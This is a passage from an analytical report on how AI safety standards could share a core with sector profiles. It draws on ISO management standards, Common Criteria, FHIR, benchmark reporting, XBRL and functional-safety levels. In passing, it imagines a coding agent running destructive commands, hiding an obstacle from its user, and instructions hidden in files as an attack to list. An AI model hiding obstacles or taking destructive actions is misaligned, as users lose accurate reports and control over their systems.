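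The 2025 resolution also addresses the delays that changing a core can cause. SecAware's *Standards development* (2022), an information security blog post, reported that the third edition of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 would probably be delayed because its main clauses had to be realigned with a revised template. Under the new rule, a committee uses the version of the common text that is current when it registers its project. Drafters of AI profiles would benefit from the same rule, since the core would not change halfway through their work. The rule wouldn't help with profiles that are already published, such as the financial one built on NIST's framework.

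### A rulebook for sector versions

Information security once had detailed rules for sector versions. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), better known as ISO/IEC 27009, explained how to extend ISO/IEC 27001 to a particular sector. Drafters could add requirements, refine existing ones, or interpret them for the sector, but they could not invalidate anything in ISO/IEC 27001. Any organisation that met the sector version would therefore also meet ISO/IEC 27001. For example, ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to have competent staff, and a sector with its own way of determining competence could require organisations to use it.

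The rulebook was more flexible about controls, the safeguards that organisations choose to deal with their risks. Drafters could not rewrite a general control, but if their sector needed one that contradicted it, they could add that control alongside the general one. This works because ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation exclude a general control if it gives a reason. Suppose a general AI control required users' messages to be deleted after 30 days, but medical law required a hospital to keep them for years. A medical profile could add a control on keeping records, and the hospital could exclude the general one and explain why. The method would not work for a mandatory requirement, because the hospital couldn't exclude it.

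ISO/IEC listed versions for telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities among the standards that meet sector needs. But *ISO/IEC PWI 27009* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), marks the 2020 edition of the rulebook as withdrawn and records that the project to replace it was abandoned on 3 May 2023.

The entry gives no reason for the withdrawal, so the case is weak evidence about modular standards. A committee might abandon a rulebook because it doesn't work, because drafters no longer need it, or because they can find the rules elsewhere. The withdrawal didn't automatically cancel the sector versions, but anyone who wanted to copy the method for AI could no longer cite a current ISO/IEC document that set it out.

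The privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 moved away from its core more clearly. It was first published in 2019 as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, so organisations also needed a security management system to conform. The 2025 edition is a stand-alone standard. A firm can now get a privacy certificate without meeting all of ISO/IEC 27001, but customers can no longer take that certificate as proof that the firm meets the security standard.

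Although privacy is a subject rather than a sector, a sector profile for AI could follow the same path. If hospitals found the general requirements expensive and not very useful, the people who wrote the medical profile could copy the parts they liked and publish a separate standard. That standard might be better for hospitals, but it would end the guarantee that made the hospital's certificate useful to the bank.

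### Medical devices, cars and aircraft

The triage assistant's developer would probably use ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. It shares many principles with ISO 9001 but doesn't follow the harmonized structure. A developer that also wanted to meet ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore find the same subjects under different clause numbers.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 13485 |
|---|---|---|
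| Documents | Clause 7 | Clause 4 |
| Leadership | Clause 5 | Clause 5 |
| Staff and skills | Clause 7 | Clause 6 |
| Carrying out the work | Clause 8 | Clause 7 |
| Audits and monitoring | Clause 9 | Clause 8 |
| Correcting problems | Clause 10 | Clause 8 |

Arora, an auditor and trainer, suggests that ISO 13485 stayed outside the common structure because it has to fit the rules of medical regulators in many countries. Its requirements on design, risk management, tracing products and monitoring them after sale are much more detailed than those in ISO 9001. This is Arora's own explanation, not one given by ISO, and he isn't convinced that the separate structure is necessary. He thinks the extra requirements on risk, for instance, could go into the common structure's clauses on risk or operational planning, and that this would make the standard much easier to implement.

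Arora is probably right that the medical material could fit under the common headings, since committees can add as many subclauses as they need. But the benefit would be fairly modest, because a developer can make a table like the one above in an afternoon. Matching clause numbers wouldn't settle the harder question of whether a test done for a medical regulator also satisfies the AI standard.

The car and aerospace industries kept closer to the general standard. Their industry bodies run their own versions of ISO 9001, IATF 16949 for cars and AS9100 for aerospace. Arora cites these industries as proof that a sector can have strict requirements and still harmonise its standard with ISO 9001.

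They are an encouraging precedent for the Cyber Risk Institute, another industry body that has added detailed requirements to another organization's general framework. They may be less relevant to coding agents, because a large carmaker can drop suppliers that don't get a certificate, while a small software firm has no such power over the company that sells it a coding agent. A group of large banks might have that power if they all asked for the same thing.

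Arora gives no figures on whether the car and aerospace versions made audits cheaper or products better. His claim that a common structure saves work is plausible, and auditors are well placed to notice it, but saving time on an audit doesn't necessarily make a company's products safer.

### How to measure whether a shared core helps

Lane's report for NIST describes how someone could find out. It covers AI standards development in general, not Annex SL, and doesn't necessarily reflect NIST's views. Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, says there is no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. She proposes starting with a "theory of change", an account of how the work that goes into a standard should produce the desired result.

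The inputs to a shared core would be the experts' time and money, the activity would be drafting the common text, and the output would be a set of standards that use it. The outcome might be shorter audits, and the goal might be fewer people harmed by AI. Counting the standards that use the common text measures only the output. Every sector could adopt the same clauses without audits getting shorter or triage assistants missing fewer heart attacks.

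Lane would have evaluators take measurements before and after the standard appears, and compare the people or organisations it affects with a similar group it doesn't affect. They would also need to account for other changes over the same period. Suppose ISO 13485 adopted the harmonized structure, and the average combined audit of a device maker's quality and AI systems then fell from 10 days to 8. Suppose also that similar audits of carmakers, whose standard hadn't changed, fell from 10 days to 9 because auditors were getting used to AI. If device makers would otherwise have followed the same trend, the new structure saved only one of the two days.

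The evaluators would also have to check audit quality. They could count missed problems that later led to a complaint or a recall. If the shorter audits missed more of these problems, the saving might not be worthwhile. Lane adds that standards can do harm, for example when governments use them to keep foreign products out of a market, so evaluators should look for harms as well as benefits.

Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, but says studies using existing data can be quite cost-effective, and certification companies presumably already know how long their audits take. Lane also recommends a feasibility study first, and suggests finding out why people don't use a standard. They may never have heard of it, in which case publicity would help, or it may not suit their needs. That kind of evidence would have made the abandoned rulebook for security standards much more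 informative.

Measuring the effect on safety would be harder. If a medical AI profile is voluntary, the most careful developers may adopt it first. Their assistants would probably have missed fewer emergencies even without it, so a simple comparison with other developers would overstate the profile's benefit. Evaluators could make a fairer comparison by tracking the same assistants before and after adoption, alongside similar assistants whose developers adopted the profile later.

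The EU's high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. To find out whether the standards behind those requirements reduce missed emergencies, hospitals would need to agree on how to count these cases and start counting before that date, because a baseline can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

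## Whether security and health-data profiles have stayed compatible

ISO keeps limits and test methods out of its management-system standards, so Annex SL can't show whether sectors could share tests of a product. Two other families of standards are closer comparisons: the Common Criteria, which governments use to certify the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, and FHIR, which hospitals use to exchange patient records. Each has a core and profiles that may not contradict it. Both cores have lasted for years, but a certificate from one country or a valid record from one hospital can still be of little use in another.

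### A catalogue for security products

According to *As You Like It!*, an article from the testing laboratory atsec, several countries had their own security criteria before they agreed on the Common Criteria, first published in 1998. The core is mostly a catalogue (Common Criteria portal, 2022). One part lists security functions, such as checking who a user is, and another lists checks that evaluators can make, such as testing the product or examining its source code.

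A *protection profile*, rather than the catalogue, specifies which of these are needed for a type of product, such as an operating system. Each developer then writes a *security target* describing its own product's security properties. An independent laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate.

Two certified products may have no security function in common, which is close to the empty core that OGC's rules permit. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US government's audit office, explains that being on the list of certified products means only that a product met the claims made for it. Developers don't have to use a profile, so a buyer may need expertise to work out what a certificate covers.

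Add-on modules let authors combine requirements without rewriting them. In the standard's example, one module covers Bluetooth and another covers wireless networks. Authors can add either or both to a base profile for operating systems or to one for mobile devices, so four documents give six combinations. Medical and financial base profiles for AI could likewise share modules for agents and generative models.

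Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes a combination of profiles has to show that the combined requirements don't lead to a contradiction. In the tightest form of conformance, a base profile must also name the modules that developers may use with it, and any two modules must name each other. An AI standard could copy these rules almost unchanged. They would help with the bank's coding agent, which might fall under both a financial profile and an agent profile.

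Each profile also specifies how closely products must follow it. Under *strict* conformance, developers can add requirements but can't weaken any. *Demonstrable* conformance accepts a different solution if it is at least as restrictive. *Exact* conformance doesn't allow additions either, so buyers can compare products more easily and nobody pays to evaluate extras. GAO found that developers tended to add features to their security targets that government agencies might not require, which raised the cost.

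*Evaluation assurance levels*, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly evaluators checked a product, not how secure it is. Evaluators also don't test assumptions about the conditions in which the product will be used. A security target can assume, for instance, that users won't write down their passwords. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version of Windows certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which limited what the certificate meant in practice. A certificate for the triage assistant could similarly assume that a nurse reads every conversation, and would then be little help to a hospital where nobody has time to do so.

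### Why recognition narrowed in 2014

Member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a developer can pay for one evaluation and sell to several governments. The arrangement used to cover assurance levels EAL1 to EAL4 (atsec, 2012). A narrower version replaced it on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency.

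The new arrangement still covers certificates up to EAL4 if the product follows a *collaborative* protection profile. The Common Criteria portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* explains that developers, laboratories, member countries and academics write these profiles together. For other products, recognition stops at EAL2 plus requirements on fixing flaws. The usual account, that countries now accept only jointly written profiles or low assurance levels, is broadly right, although countries still recognise certificates issued under the old rules and treat a newer certificate at a higher level as an EAL2 certificate.

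The official reason for joint profiles was comparability. In the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all member countries agreed that the profiles would help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", and they wanted to use them for government purchasing in several countries. Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit for evaluations that did not use a joint profile.

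atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) gives a blunter explanation, which is that some countries had apparently concluded that they couldn't trust others' certificates at the levels they had been accepting. This is one critic's reading, but it fits the official one. Evaluators at higher levels have to use more judgement, and a country that doubts another's evaluators has good reason to ask for a more specific test.

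The countries still use the standard very differently. The table gives the certificates active in July 2025 for the six countries with the most, based on the Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products List*.

| Country | Active certificates | EAL4 or higher | No assurance level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 407 | 378 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 300 | 265 | 0 |
| Germany | 252 | 161 | 1 |
| United States | 186 | 0 | 186 |
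| Japan | 146 | 0 | 97 |
| Canada | 139 | 6 | 102 |

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that European profiles let customers choose an assurance level, while American ones specify the checks for each technology and offer no choice of level. The American certificates aren't necessarily worse, because the European approach examines some products in great depth while the American one makes products of the same type easier to compare. But a buyer can't rank a French smart card at EAL5 against an American product with no level, even though both certificates come from the same standard.

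Of the 1,794 active certificates worldwide, 999 were at EAL3 or above. Other members of the arrangement only have to recognise those certificates at EAL2, unless the products follow a joint profile. A government that wants more assurance can run its own evaluation, but atsec warned that a customer requiring an evaluation outside the arrangement would have to pay the whole cost. Under a separate agreement, SOG-IS, European countries accepted higher levels from one another. The EU then rolled out its own certification scheme in 2025, according to ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a conference notice.

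The core allows both approaches without settling this disagreement. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) describes them in the 2022 edition: a specification-based approach that uses exact conformance, and an attack-based one that uses assurance levels with strict or demonstrable conformance. Both sides can correctly say they follow the Common Criteria. Drafters of an AI core will be tempted to allow both approaches too if, say, American regulators want fixed tests and European ones want expert judgement. That would keep everyone in the same standard, but their certificates might not be comparable.

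The share of evaluations claiming a profile rose from less than 5% to over 70% in about ten years, atsec reports. By July 2026, the Common Criteria portal's *Protection Profiles* had 285 entries, though some profiles appear more than once. The list includes firewall profiles from France, Germany, Sweden and South Korea, at assurance levels from EAL1 to above EAL5. Some of this variety is useful, because a home user needs less protection than an army. But four countries wrote profiles for much the same product, and a shared core was supposed to reduce such duplication.

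Smart cards and similar devices account for 92 of the entries, and *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that smart cards make up 32% of all certificates. A smart card does a few well-defined things and faces familiar attacks. The triage assistant might have a similarly precise profile, but a coding agent that can do almost anything on a computer would be much harder to cover.

### What the certificates cost

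The detailed cost figures are old. Shostack's *Common Criteria* quotes a press report that put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that 10 to 18 months was common and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Estimates were broadly similar in 2023, when Janovsky and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the duration at months or even years.

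The benefit to buyers is less clear. GAO reported that evaluations found flaws and led developers to improve their processes, but that nobody had measured the American programme's effectiveness. Janovsky and colleagues point to serious flaws in products certified at high levels, including some that let attackers recover private keys. They also found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, though those requirements may be more common in products that are easier to secure.

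### Health records that conform but don't connect

FHIR comes from HL7, a health-data standards body. The core of FHIR consists of *resources*, which are templates for things such as a patient, a diagnosis or a prescription. HL7 tries to include the elements that most systems need and leaves the rest to *extensions*, which anyone can define. Most elements are optional so that a dentist and an intensive care unit can use the same template. An *implementation guide* collects the profiles that a country or project wants people to use. The main American guide is US Core.

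Suppose the triage assistant records when a patient's chest pain began and sends the record to a cardiology clinic. The onset field in FHIR's template for a medical condition can hold a date and time, an age, a period, a range or free text. The hospital's profile allows only free text, because patients say things like "since breakfast". The clinic's profile allows only a date and time, because its software calculates how long the pain has lasted.

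Both profiles follow the core, and each system can pass every check against its own profile. But the clinic's software can't accept "since breakfast" as an onset. A record can satisfy both profiles only by omitting the onset, and no record can satisfy both if either profile requires it.

The rule against contradicting the core doesn't prevent this. If *H* is the set of records that meet the hospital's profile and *K* the set that meet the clinic's, the rule guarantees that *H* ⊆ *C* and *K* ⊆ *C*, but not that *H* and *K* overlap. An AI standard could have the same problem if the medical profile required a system to explain every refusal and a security module forbade it to reveal why it had refused. Both would be consistent with a core that had no rule on explanations, but no medical system could meet both.

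Hospitals in a country can avoid the problem by adopting the same national guide, but it can recur between countries. FHIR's core has no field for ethnicity, so the American and British guides each add one, with different categories. If the triage assistant's developer wanted to compare missed emergencies by ethnic group in the two countries, it would have to map the categories by hand, and some wouldn't match.

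HL7 sensibly requires systems to recognise additions that change the meaning of the rest of a record. A system can normally ignore an extension it doesn't recognise, but not one of these *modifier* extensions, which could, for instance, turn a prescription into an instruction not to take the drug. AI profiles could likewise mark additions that change what a result means. If the medical profile counts a referral to a nurse as a correct answer, a bank needs to know that before it compares success rates.

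The onset example shows how an exchange can fail, but not how often this happens. Countries publish their Common Criteria certificates in one place, while a hospital can write a FHIR profile without telling anyone, so even a careful count of published profiles would miss some. Failures are even harder to count, because a system that ignores an unfamiliar field may not record doing so. FHIR is therefore good evidence that valid profiles can be incompatible, but weak evidence of how much harm this causes.

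### Four design choices

| Design choice | Common Criteria | FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write a profile? | Governments, industry groups and others; recognition above EAL2 requires a joint profile | Anyone |
| May it loosen the core? | No; some profiles also forbid additions | No, but anyone can add extensions |
| Do machines test conformance? | Mostly human evaluators | Software checks the structure and codes of a record |
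| How do core updates reach profiles? | Each profile names the edition it follows; its authors have to revise it | Each profile is tied to a release; its authors have to revise it |

Who may write a profile probably matters most for fragmentation. FHIR lets a hospital quickly write a profile for its own problem, but another hospital may solve the same problem differently. A joint security profile needs an international group to agree, which takes longer but leaves fewer versions to reconcile. The Common Criteria countries also allow national profiles but give them less recognition abroad. This seems a good compromise for AI, because a sector could experiment with its own profile without obliging anyone else to trust the results.

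Neither the security core nor the health-data core lets profiles loosen its requirements, so loosening can't explain the incompatible security certificates or the incompatible health records. Both cores leave important decisions open, and profile authors make those decisions differently.

Machine testing makes conformance easier to check and leaves less room for national differences in judgement. HL7's validation software can check a record in seconds, and two hospitals running the same version should get the same answer. But the software can't detect that the date recorded for the chest pain is wrong. Human evaluators can notice that a product's design makes no sense, but relying on their judgement is partly why their work is slow and why countries may disagree about it.

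Profiles do not update automatically when either standard changes. ISO/IEC published the fifth edition of the Common Criteria's first part in May 2026, but two months later the list of profiles still included some from 1999. HL7 published FHIR's fifth release in 2023, but US Core stayed on the fourth. Developers therefore do not have to rebuild their products whenever the core changes. However, two profiles can conform to different versions of the core, so a certificate has to state the version.

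### When the product changes within months

Certificates for security products usually stay listed for five years, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), and each applies to a fixed configuration. If the software firm's coding agent got a new model every three months and an evaluation took a year, the certificate would be four models out of date when it was issued.

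The American programme let developers who upgraded a product have only the changes validated. That can work when engineers replace one component and know what it affects. It is much riskier for a language model because, as with the medical versions of Llama, further training can make earlier safety results badly wrong. Evaluators would probably have to rerun the main tests after each model change, even one the developer called minor.

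Many security requirements are also easier to verify than AI requirements. A laboratory can check directly whether a product uses encryption keys of at least 2,048 bits, but it can only estimate from a sample whether the triage assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, and the result can change with the patients. The Common Criteria's catalogue is therefore a better model for the coding agent's permissions and logs than for the quality of its code.

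FHIR's core can stay stable partly because facts such as a date of birth don't change. The stable parts of an AI assessment are probably the counting rules and the report fields, such as the number of cases, the number of failures and the exact model version. Software could reject a report that left out any of these fields, which would save assessors from chasing missing information, but it couldn't check whether the cases were realistic.

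Lists of hazards should go in documents that committees can revise quickly. The EU's security scheme already keeps some of this material in separate technical documents. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, updates these documents, including those on rating attacks against smart cards, to reflect new technology and threats. An AI standard could list attacks on coding agents in a similar document. If researchers found a new way to hide instructions in a file, the committee could add it without reopening the core or every profile.

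Laboratories would then need tests they could repeat quickly. The illustrative triage clause uses 299 incomplete cases. At a minute per answer, each clinician would need about five hours, so a hospital could reasonably ask for a new result whenever the model changed. A limit of one missed emergency in 10,000 would require 30,000 tests, far too many to repeat that often.

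## Whether a shared taxonomy makes safety claims comparable

Software can reject a report with an empty field, but it can't check whether two developers filled in a field the same way. A *taxonomy*, an agreed list of categories with definitions, is supposed to help developers do so. If it worked well enough, a buyer could use it to compare *safety claims*, which are statements that a named system meets a stated safety level under stated conditions of use.

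Suppose the core defines a "serious error" as one that could cause lasting harm to a person or an organisation, and all three developers adopt it. They then report serious error rates of 1% for the triage assistant, 2% for the memo generator and 0.1% for the coding agent. The coding agent looks the safest.

For that to be right, the developers have to use the same word for the same kind of event, measure the same quantity, and mean the same level of safety by the same number. The taxonomy meets the first condition. But the triage developer may have divided missed emergencies by all emergencies, the memo developer may have counted memos with at least one serious mistake, and the coding developer may have counted individual commands. Even if they all counted the same way, a 1% chance of missing a heart attack would be less safe than a 1% chance of losing an afternoon's work.

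A committee could add a counting rule to each definition. That would help a lot, but the committee would then be writing a test method and would face the sector differences that make shared test methods hard.

### One detector, two workplaces

Even a carefully defined quantity can mean different things in different sectors. Suppose a company sells a detector that reads AI-written documents and flags those with a serious error. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so it flags 95% of the documents with a serious error and passes 95% of the rest. A bank uses it on credit memos, 20% of which contain a serious error, and a hospital uses it on triage summaries, 1% of which contain one.

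If *p* is the share of documents with an error, the share of alarms that are right is

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

For every 10,000 documents, this gives:

| | Bank (20% have an error) | Hospital (1% have an error) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct alarms | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Missed errors | 100 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 83% | 16% |

The seller can truthfully tell both customers that the detector is 95% accurate, but most of the hospital's alarms are false, as were most of the alarms from the triage assistant on the telephone advice line.

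Although the bank can put more trust in an alarm, the hospital can put more trust in a document that passes the check. About 1.3% of the memos that pass still contain an error, compared with 0.05% of the triage summaries. Neither could learn this from a taxonomy, even one that defined "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "false alarm" perfectly, because the difference depends on how many errors there were to begin with.

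### One command or a whole task

The coding agent's 0.1% has a different problem. Suppose it is the chance that any one command does something destructive, such as deleting a file that the agent should have left alone. If a task takes 200 commands and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one destructive action during the task is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Over ten such tasks, it is about 86%. A developer that reports 0.1% per command and one that reports 18% per task could be describing the same agent. A buyer who set the 0.1% beside the memo generator's 2% per memo would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

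The assumption that failures are independent matters a lot. An agent that misunderstands a task may run one destructive command after another, which concentrates the failures in a few tasks. In the extreme case, every command is destructive in one task out of 1,000 and none are in the rest, so the chance that a task includes a destructive command is only 0.1%. If the agent never makes more than one destructive mistake in a task, the chance is 20%. The rate per command is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't work out the risk per task from it without knowing how the failures cluster. To report that risk, the developer would have to count the tasks in which a failure occurred.

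### Word lists and a risk label

The U.S. Treasury released its AI Lexicon in February 2026 alongside the financial framework, whose control objectives let each bank set its own performance limits. The Treasury said that inconsistent terminology had made AI harder to govern and oversee. Common definitions of AI concepts, capabilities and risk categories should help regulators, engineers, lawyers and managers understand one another. The definitions come partly from academic publications, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. Banks don't have to use them, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the Lexicon and the framework will become an important reference in examinations and contract negotiations.

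A shared taxonomy is useful because an examiner who asks a bank about hallucinations will get a better answer if both use the word for the same thing. But two banks that agree on the definition can still count hallucinations differently. One might count each hallucinated figure, while the other counts each memo that contains one.

Health care has a separate list of definitions, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* (April 2026), which responds to a lack of "shared, sector-specific language" for clinical, technical and compliance staff. Even if a hospital and a bank each followed their own sector's definitions, somebody would still have to check that the two lists agree.

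AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks, goes further than a word list by including test prompts, sorted into hazard categories such as violent crime and self-harm. In February 2026 its publisher, the industry consortium MLCommons, announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to supply the measurements that governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 leave out.

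Under the plan, developers would practise on private benchmarks while building a model, then take an official test. MLCommons would turn the results into a risk label that managers and buyers could read without technical knowledge. If two developers took the same official test, their results would measure the same quantity, which is a real improvement on sharing only a vocabulary. A hospital choosing a model for its triage assistant could reasonably use the label to narrow its options.

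The label would be less useful for comparing a triage assistant with a memo generator. It describes a model, and a general model's test results often don't apply to a finished product in a particular sector. A single label, like an average score, can also hide the hazards a model handles badly, and the hospital and the bank would care about different hazards.

MLCommons also plans to adapt the benchmarks to languages, regions and industries. That should make them more relevant, but the same label could then rest on different tests. "Low risk" on a medical test and "low risk" on a financial test would be comparable only if someone had decided how much financial harm is equivalent to a given amount of medical harm. The announcement was mostly about intentions and did not explain how labels based on different tests would be made comparable.

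### When two organisations report the same benchmark

A benchmark's name is also a kind of shared category. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied how much a shared name guarantees. They built software that collects published test results, matches the different names people use for the same model or benchmark, and flags what each report leaves out. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

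Reuel and colleagues checked whether reports gave the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Tests of agents also need an evaluation plan and a statement of limits, but none of the agent results included either.

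In 180 cases, both the developer and an independent party had reported on the same model and benchmark. The independent reports gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports gave none.

It is difficult to check whether different organisations get the same score because they rarely test the same model on the same benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among the remaining 900 or so pairs, which more than one party had reported, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 7.2% of cases.

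That low disagreement rate depends on what is counted in the denominator. Only 181 groups contained scores from several organisations for the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The lower figure presumably includes many pairs where the organisations used the same benchmark name but had no metric in common, so their scores could not disagree. The 52% is more informative for a buyer who finds two scores that look comparable.

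Some of the gaps between reported scores are large enough to change a decision. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. If a standard required 95%, the same model would pass on one report and fail on another. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model, in which case the reports didn't name the model precisely enough for their scores to be compared.

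The 52% may overstate the disagreement. The 5% cut-off doesn't allow for chance, and two careful testers could easily end up 5 points apart on a benchmark of 100 questions. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software sometimes misidentifies one benchmark as another, which would create false disagreements. And 181 groups are a tiny part of the record, so nobody knows how often a second organisation would reproduce the other scores.

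They propose giving every score a more exact name. Instead of "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", a reader would see the family of benchmarks, the collection the result came from, the particular benchmark, the part of it the model attempted, and the scoring rule. The score in this example is accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. If the settings were also attached, a reader could usually tell whether two scores measure the same quantity.

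Reuel and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether a score is high enough to be safe, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. They also worry that developers will present a complete report as proof of a good evaluation. A developer could fill in every field for a test that has nothing to do with triage.

### Financial reports with custom tags

Accountants have used a shared taxonomy that users can extend for much longer. Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a machine-readable tag. Software can then find "depreciation" in thousands of reports without anybody reading them. The SEC phased the rule in over three years, starting with the largest companies.

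The tags come from a standard taxonomy. A company may create its own tag only if the taxonomy has no suitable one, according to *U.S. GAAP* (2024), an SEC staff analysis. The SEC has acknowledged that custom tags could make companies harder to compare. Between 2017 and 2020, custom tags made up 16% to 21% of the tags in annual reports, depending on the year and the type of company. In 2024 the rate fell for every group except the largest companies, where it stayed flat.

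*Flex or Break?* examined a sample of custom tags from filings made between April 2009 and June 2010 and found that 40% had the same meaning as a tag already in the taxonomy. AI developers could similarly add redundant categories to a taxonomy of hazards, especially if a new category made an embarrassing number less conspicuous.

The effect on comparability depends on what researchers measure. *The impact of XBRL on financial statement structural comparability* (Yang, Liu and Zhu, 2018) found that the structure of companies' financial statements became more comparable after the rule. But *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that the statements as a whole became less comparable in the first years, and that companies with more custom tags were less comparable.

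Both findings can be true, because companies can lay out their statements the same way but calculate the entries differently. Dhole and colleagues give some evidence for this. They found that comparability fell for selling, general and administrative expenses, where companies have a lot of discretion, but did not change for depreciation. In an AI report, companies probably have more discretion over what counts as "serious errors" than over "number of test cases", so their error figures would probably be less comparable.

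Custom tags may not have caused all of the decline. A company with an unusual business needs more of them and would be hard to compare anyway, and the rule came just after a financial crisis. Some evidence also suggests that the harm fades. *The Impact of Extensions in XBRL Disclosure on Financial Information Environment*, a dissertation, found that custom tags made financial information worse at first but better later, as people learned how to use them. That is plausible, since a good custom tag gives investors information that the standard list leaves out.

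Italy chose not to allow custom tags. According to *Critical reflection on XBRL*, which compares the Italian and American systems, this makes the data fully comparable but loses details specific to each company. An AI core with a closed list of hazards would have the same weakness. If the list had no category for an agent that hides an obstacle from its user, developers would have to file such cases under another category, and readers would not know about them.

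As a compromise, European rules have a company link each custom tag to a wider or narrower standard tag. XBRL International's *SEC analyse extension use* explains that software can then follow these links. A medical profile could link "emergency marked as non-urgent" to a wider core category, such as "harmful omission", and a coding profile could link "obstacle not reported" to the same one. A reader could then find all the harmful omissions in both sectors, but should not add them up, because the total would give the same weight to an unreported missing file and a missed heart attack.

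If many companies invent similar tags, the taxonomy's maintainers can add a standard one. XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) describes finding and grouping these tags as slow work. A committee maintaining an AI taxonomy would have to do this too, and probably more often, since new kinds of AI failure appear much faster than new kinds of expense.

### Safety levels that don't convert

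Engineers who work on brakes, signals and industrial machines also have a common vocabulary. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, rates each safety function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. Several industries have their own standards based on it, including ISO 26262 for cars, which uses *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) from A to D. Both scales rank how much assurance a function needs, but the levels on one don't convert directly to levels on the other.

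A SIL depends only on the probability of failure in a stated mode of operation, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. For example, software that runs continuously at SIL 3 must have a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 10 million per hour. An ASIL instead depends on three variables, and ISO 26262 doesn't set precise numbers for acceptable failure probabilities.

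Blanquart, Baufreton and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-domain analysis and comparison of safety standards*, use headlights to show what determines an ASIL. The level for headlights failing on an unlit road at night depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often cars drive in those conditions, and whether the driver could still stop somewhere safe. Headlights on a car model used only in well-lit cities could have a lower level, even if they failed just as often.

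A car part's ASIL therefore depends on assumptions about roads and drivers. Suppose a company puts a car's steering controller in a driverless warehouse vehicle. The ASIL was based partly on a driver being able to react to a fault, so it no longer describes the risk, even though the controller hasn't changed. To convert the ASIL to a SIL, an engineer would have to work out a failure rate that the ASIL doesn't include and check whether the design suits a vehicle without a driver.

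Even two machines with the same SIL can expose people to different amounts of risk. At the SIL 3 limit, the chance of a dangerous failure during a year is about 1 in 25,000 for a machine that runs 400 hours and about 1 in 1,100 for one that runs continuously. As with the coding agent's commands and tasks, the buyer has to know how much exposure the number covers.

The evidence behind the levels differs too. Blanquart and colleagues, a working group with members from companies such as Airbus and Renault, report that the railway standard highly recommends formal methods (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) at its highest level, while the aviation standard doesn't recommend them even at its highest. The group found that the industries agree on basic principles and could share tools, such as those for safety analysis, but it did not expect much reuse of whole systems across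 industries. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* warns that the levels for cars and machinery are not interchangeable.

Machine builders would still like to use car components, because they have trouble finding complex sensors certified to IEC 61508. The consultancy Gofore (2025) reports that the standard's third edition starts to explain how to adopt equipment developed for cars. One part of the new edition was still a draft open to objections until July 2026, according to VDE's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). So engineers can reuse components from another sector, but they have to justify each one rather than look up an equivalent level in a table.

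*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI agents, with eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, for how well developers have engineered a released agent. Language models judge 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level. In a trial, repeating the judging on the same evidence produced the same level for 27 of 30 public agents. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same.

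This is an early proposal, mostly by employees of one company, and by its own account the levels have not yet been validated. But the result is a useful warning for anyone who wants to put "level 2" on a certificate, because an assessor who read different files from the same agent might have assigned a different level.

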